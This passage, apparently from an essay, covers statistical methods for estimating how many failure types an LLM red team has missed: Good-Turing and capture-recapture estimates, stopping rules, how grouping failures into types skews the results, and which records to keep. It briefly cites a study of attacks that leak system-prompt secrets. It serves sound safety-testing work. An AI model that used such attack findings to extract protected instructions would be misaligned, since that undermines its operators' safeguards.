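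This works only if the test users resemble the eventual users and the data count every encounter. Public bug lists don't qualify, because people usually report a bug once no matter how many users encounter it. An AI developer could collect better data by having a classifier check a random sample of real conversations, but the estimate would leave out any failure the classifier can't recognise.

The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. With 100 encounters, it was too low in 11%. They tested the method only on simulated data.

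The bound also applies only to the current version. Suppose 30% of users hit a crash at sign-in. Once the developer fixes it, those users will reach parts of the program they had never seen, and the old reports can't show what they will find there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that their method automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects, but this is true only until someone fixes the defect in front. Developers who retrain a model after red teaming need a new estimate for the same reason.

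The bound doesn't cover deliberate attackers, because they look for failures that ordinary users would almost never encounter. The fraction also gives trivial and catastrophic failures equal weight, so a developer worried about biological weapons can't rely on it.

### Rules for stopping

These estimates can give a red team a better reason to stop than a deadline or a first success. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which is about the decisions that AI agents face repeatedly, gives the simplest rule. If 150 conversations in a row produce no new kind of decision, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of future conversations (3/150) will produce one. A red team could apply the same rule to successful attacks and new failure types. The rule assumes that the team chose 150 in advance and that the mix of tasks stays the same, so the count starts again if the red teamers move to a new topic.

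Another option is to stop when new finds become too rare to justify continuing. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping a fuzzer when it reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. Attanayake and colleagues plan to test a more elaborate rule. They would run the fuzzer until the number of items found exactly once equalled the number found exactly twice, then estimate the total number of items and continue until the fuzzer had found that many. They published their plan in February 2026, before they had results.

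A bad stopping rule can end a search too early or too late. In Böhme's experiments, the fuzzer's own rule was to stop after a full round with no new path. On one program it would have stopped after six hours with an estimated 14% of paths still unfound, and on another it would have continued past 48 hours with almost nothing left to find.

### Few uses on language models

No published red-teaming exercise on a language model appears to have used either method to estimate how many failure types it missed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) asks developers to document the uncertainty that remains after testing, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls for better ways to test for rare failures, but there is no standard way to do either.

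Existing uses of species estimation and capture-recapture are on problems close to red teaming. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses species methods to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. Theodoro lists a project that used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of web applications was. Another project used language models to look for wrong labels in data, but its confidence intervals, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

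Data from a study by Snyk (2026), a security company, would suit these methods. Language models reviewed the same code five times under identical conditions and reported 161 problems that weren't on the company's reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run, 59 in two, three or four runs, and 22 in all five. Even if all 59 appeared in exactly two runs, Chao's formula, with n as the number of runs, gives at least 43 more problems that the models would report in further runs. Some of the one-off reports may be false alarms, so this is an estimate of additional reports, not additional real flaws.

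### Splitting and merging failure types

Every estimate here depends on what counts as one type. The next table shows three ways judges could sort the attacks made by the two teams that found 40 and 30 types. In the second row, they split ten of the shared types into two types each, one found by each team. In the third, they merge each of ten types found only by team A with one found only by team B.

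| How judges sort the attacks | Shared types | Types found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Ten shared types split in two | 10 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Ten pairs merged | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The estimated number of missed types ranges from 0 to 60, with no change in what the red teams did. The Good-Turing estimate is just as sensitive to how judges group attacks into types. If they treat every wording as its own type, every type appears only once and the estimate is 100%. If they merge the 12 types that appear only once into broader ones, it drops from 6% to zero.

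Sorting failures is also difficult. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) sorted the reasoning failures of 12 language models and found that the same category was the most common in every model. It concludes that this was mostly due to the classifier. Biologists have similar trouble. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

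Organisers should therefore fix the sorting rule before they see the results. The rule must specify when a failure deserves a new category, because if it only lists categories, no failure can count as a new type once a team has found everything on the list, however unlike the others it is. One possible rule is that two failures belong to the same type if the same repair would stop both, although testing repairs takes a lot of work. A team can also calculate the estimate with both a broad scheme and a detailed one and publish both results. If the two estimates differ as much as the rows of the table, readers will know not to rely on either.

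### What a red team has to record

Most of the necessary records are easy to keep, but organisers often throw them away. Duplicates are the most important, since both methods depend on repeated finds. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) counted only the first successful attack on each target. Of the 170 successes that involved a foreign language, 119 used French, but the researchers explain that they tried French first and used other languages only on the remaining targets. Such records can't show how many other attacks would have worked. Prizes that go only to the first finder cause a similar loss of information.

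A team needs to count its failed attempts to estimate how much searching it will take to find a new type of failure. In the example with 200 successes, the chance that the next success is a new type is 6%. If those successes took 2,000 attempts, the chance per attempt is only 0.6%. System cards usually leave out the number of attempts, so outsiders can't make this calculation. Failed attempts also show which areas the team tried.

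Each record also needs the red teamer's name or a code for it. If one crowdworker adds 200 successful rewordings of a known trick to the 200 successes, the Good-Turing estimate halves to 3%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. Counting people instead of attacks avoids this problem. If five of 20 red teamers each found at least one failure type that nobody else found, then by Lee and Böhme's method the chance that another similar red teamer would find a new type is 5/20, or 25%.

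Organisers also have to record the instructions, the version of the model and what each person knew about earlier finds. Sharing finds helps a red team search more widely, but it biases the capture-recapture estimate. People who copy each other make the overlap too large, and people who avoid known failures make it too small. One solution is to give two teams the same broad instructions and let them share results only after the organiser has calculated the estimate. Judges should sort the failures without knowing which team found them.

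A team can then test its estimate by continuing to search. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that software testers, unlike ecologists, can measure adaptive bias during a search by comparing predictions with what they find. If a team has had 200 successes, with 12 failure types found once and six found twice, the formula Böhme used for such predictions gives about five new types in the next 100 successes. If the team finds 15, the search has probably reached an area it had been missing, and the organiser should discard the old estimate.
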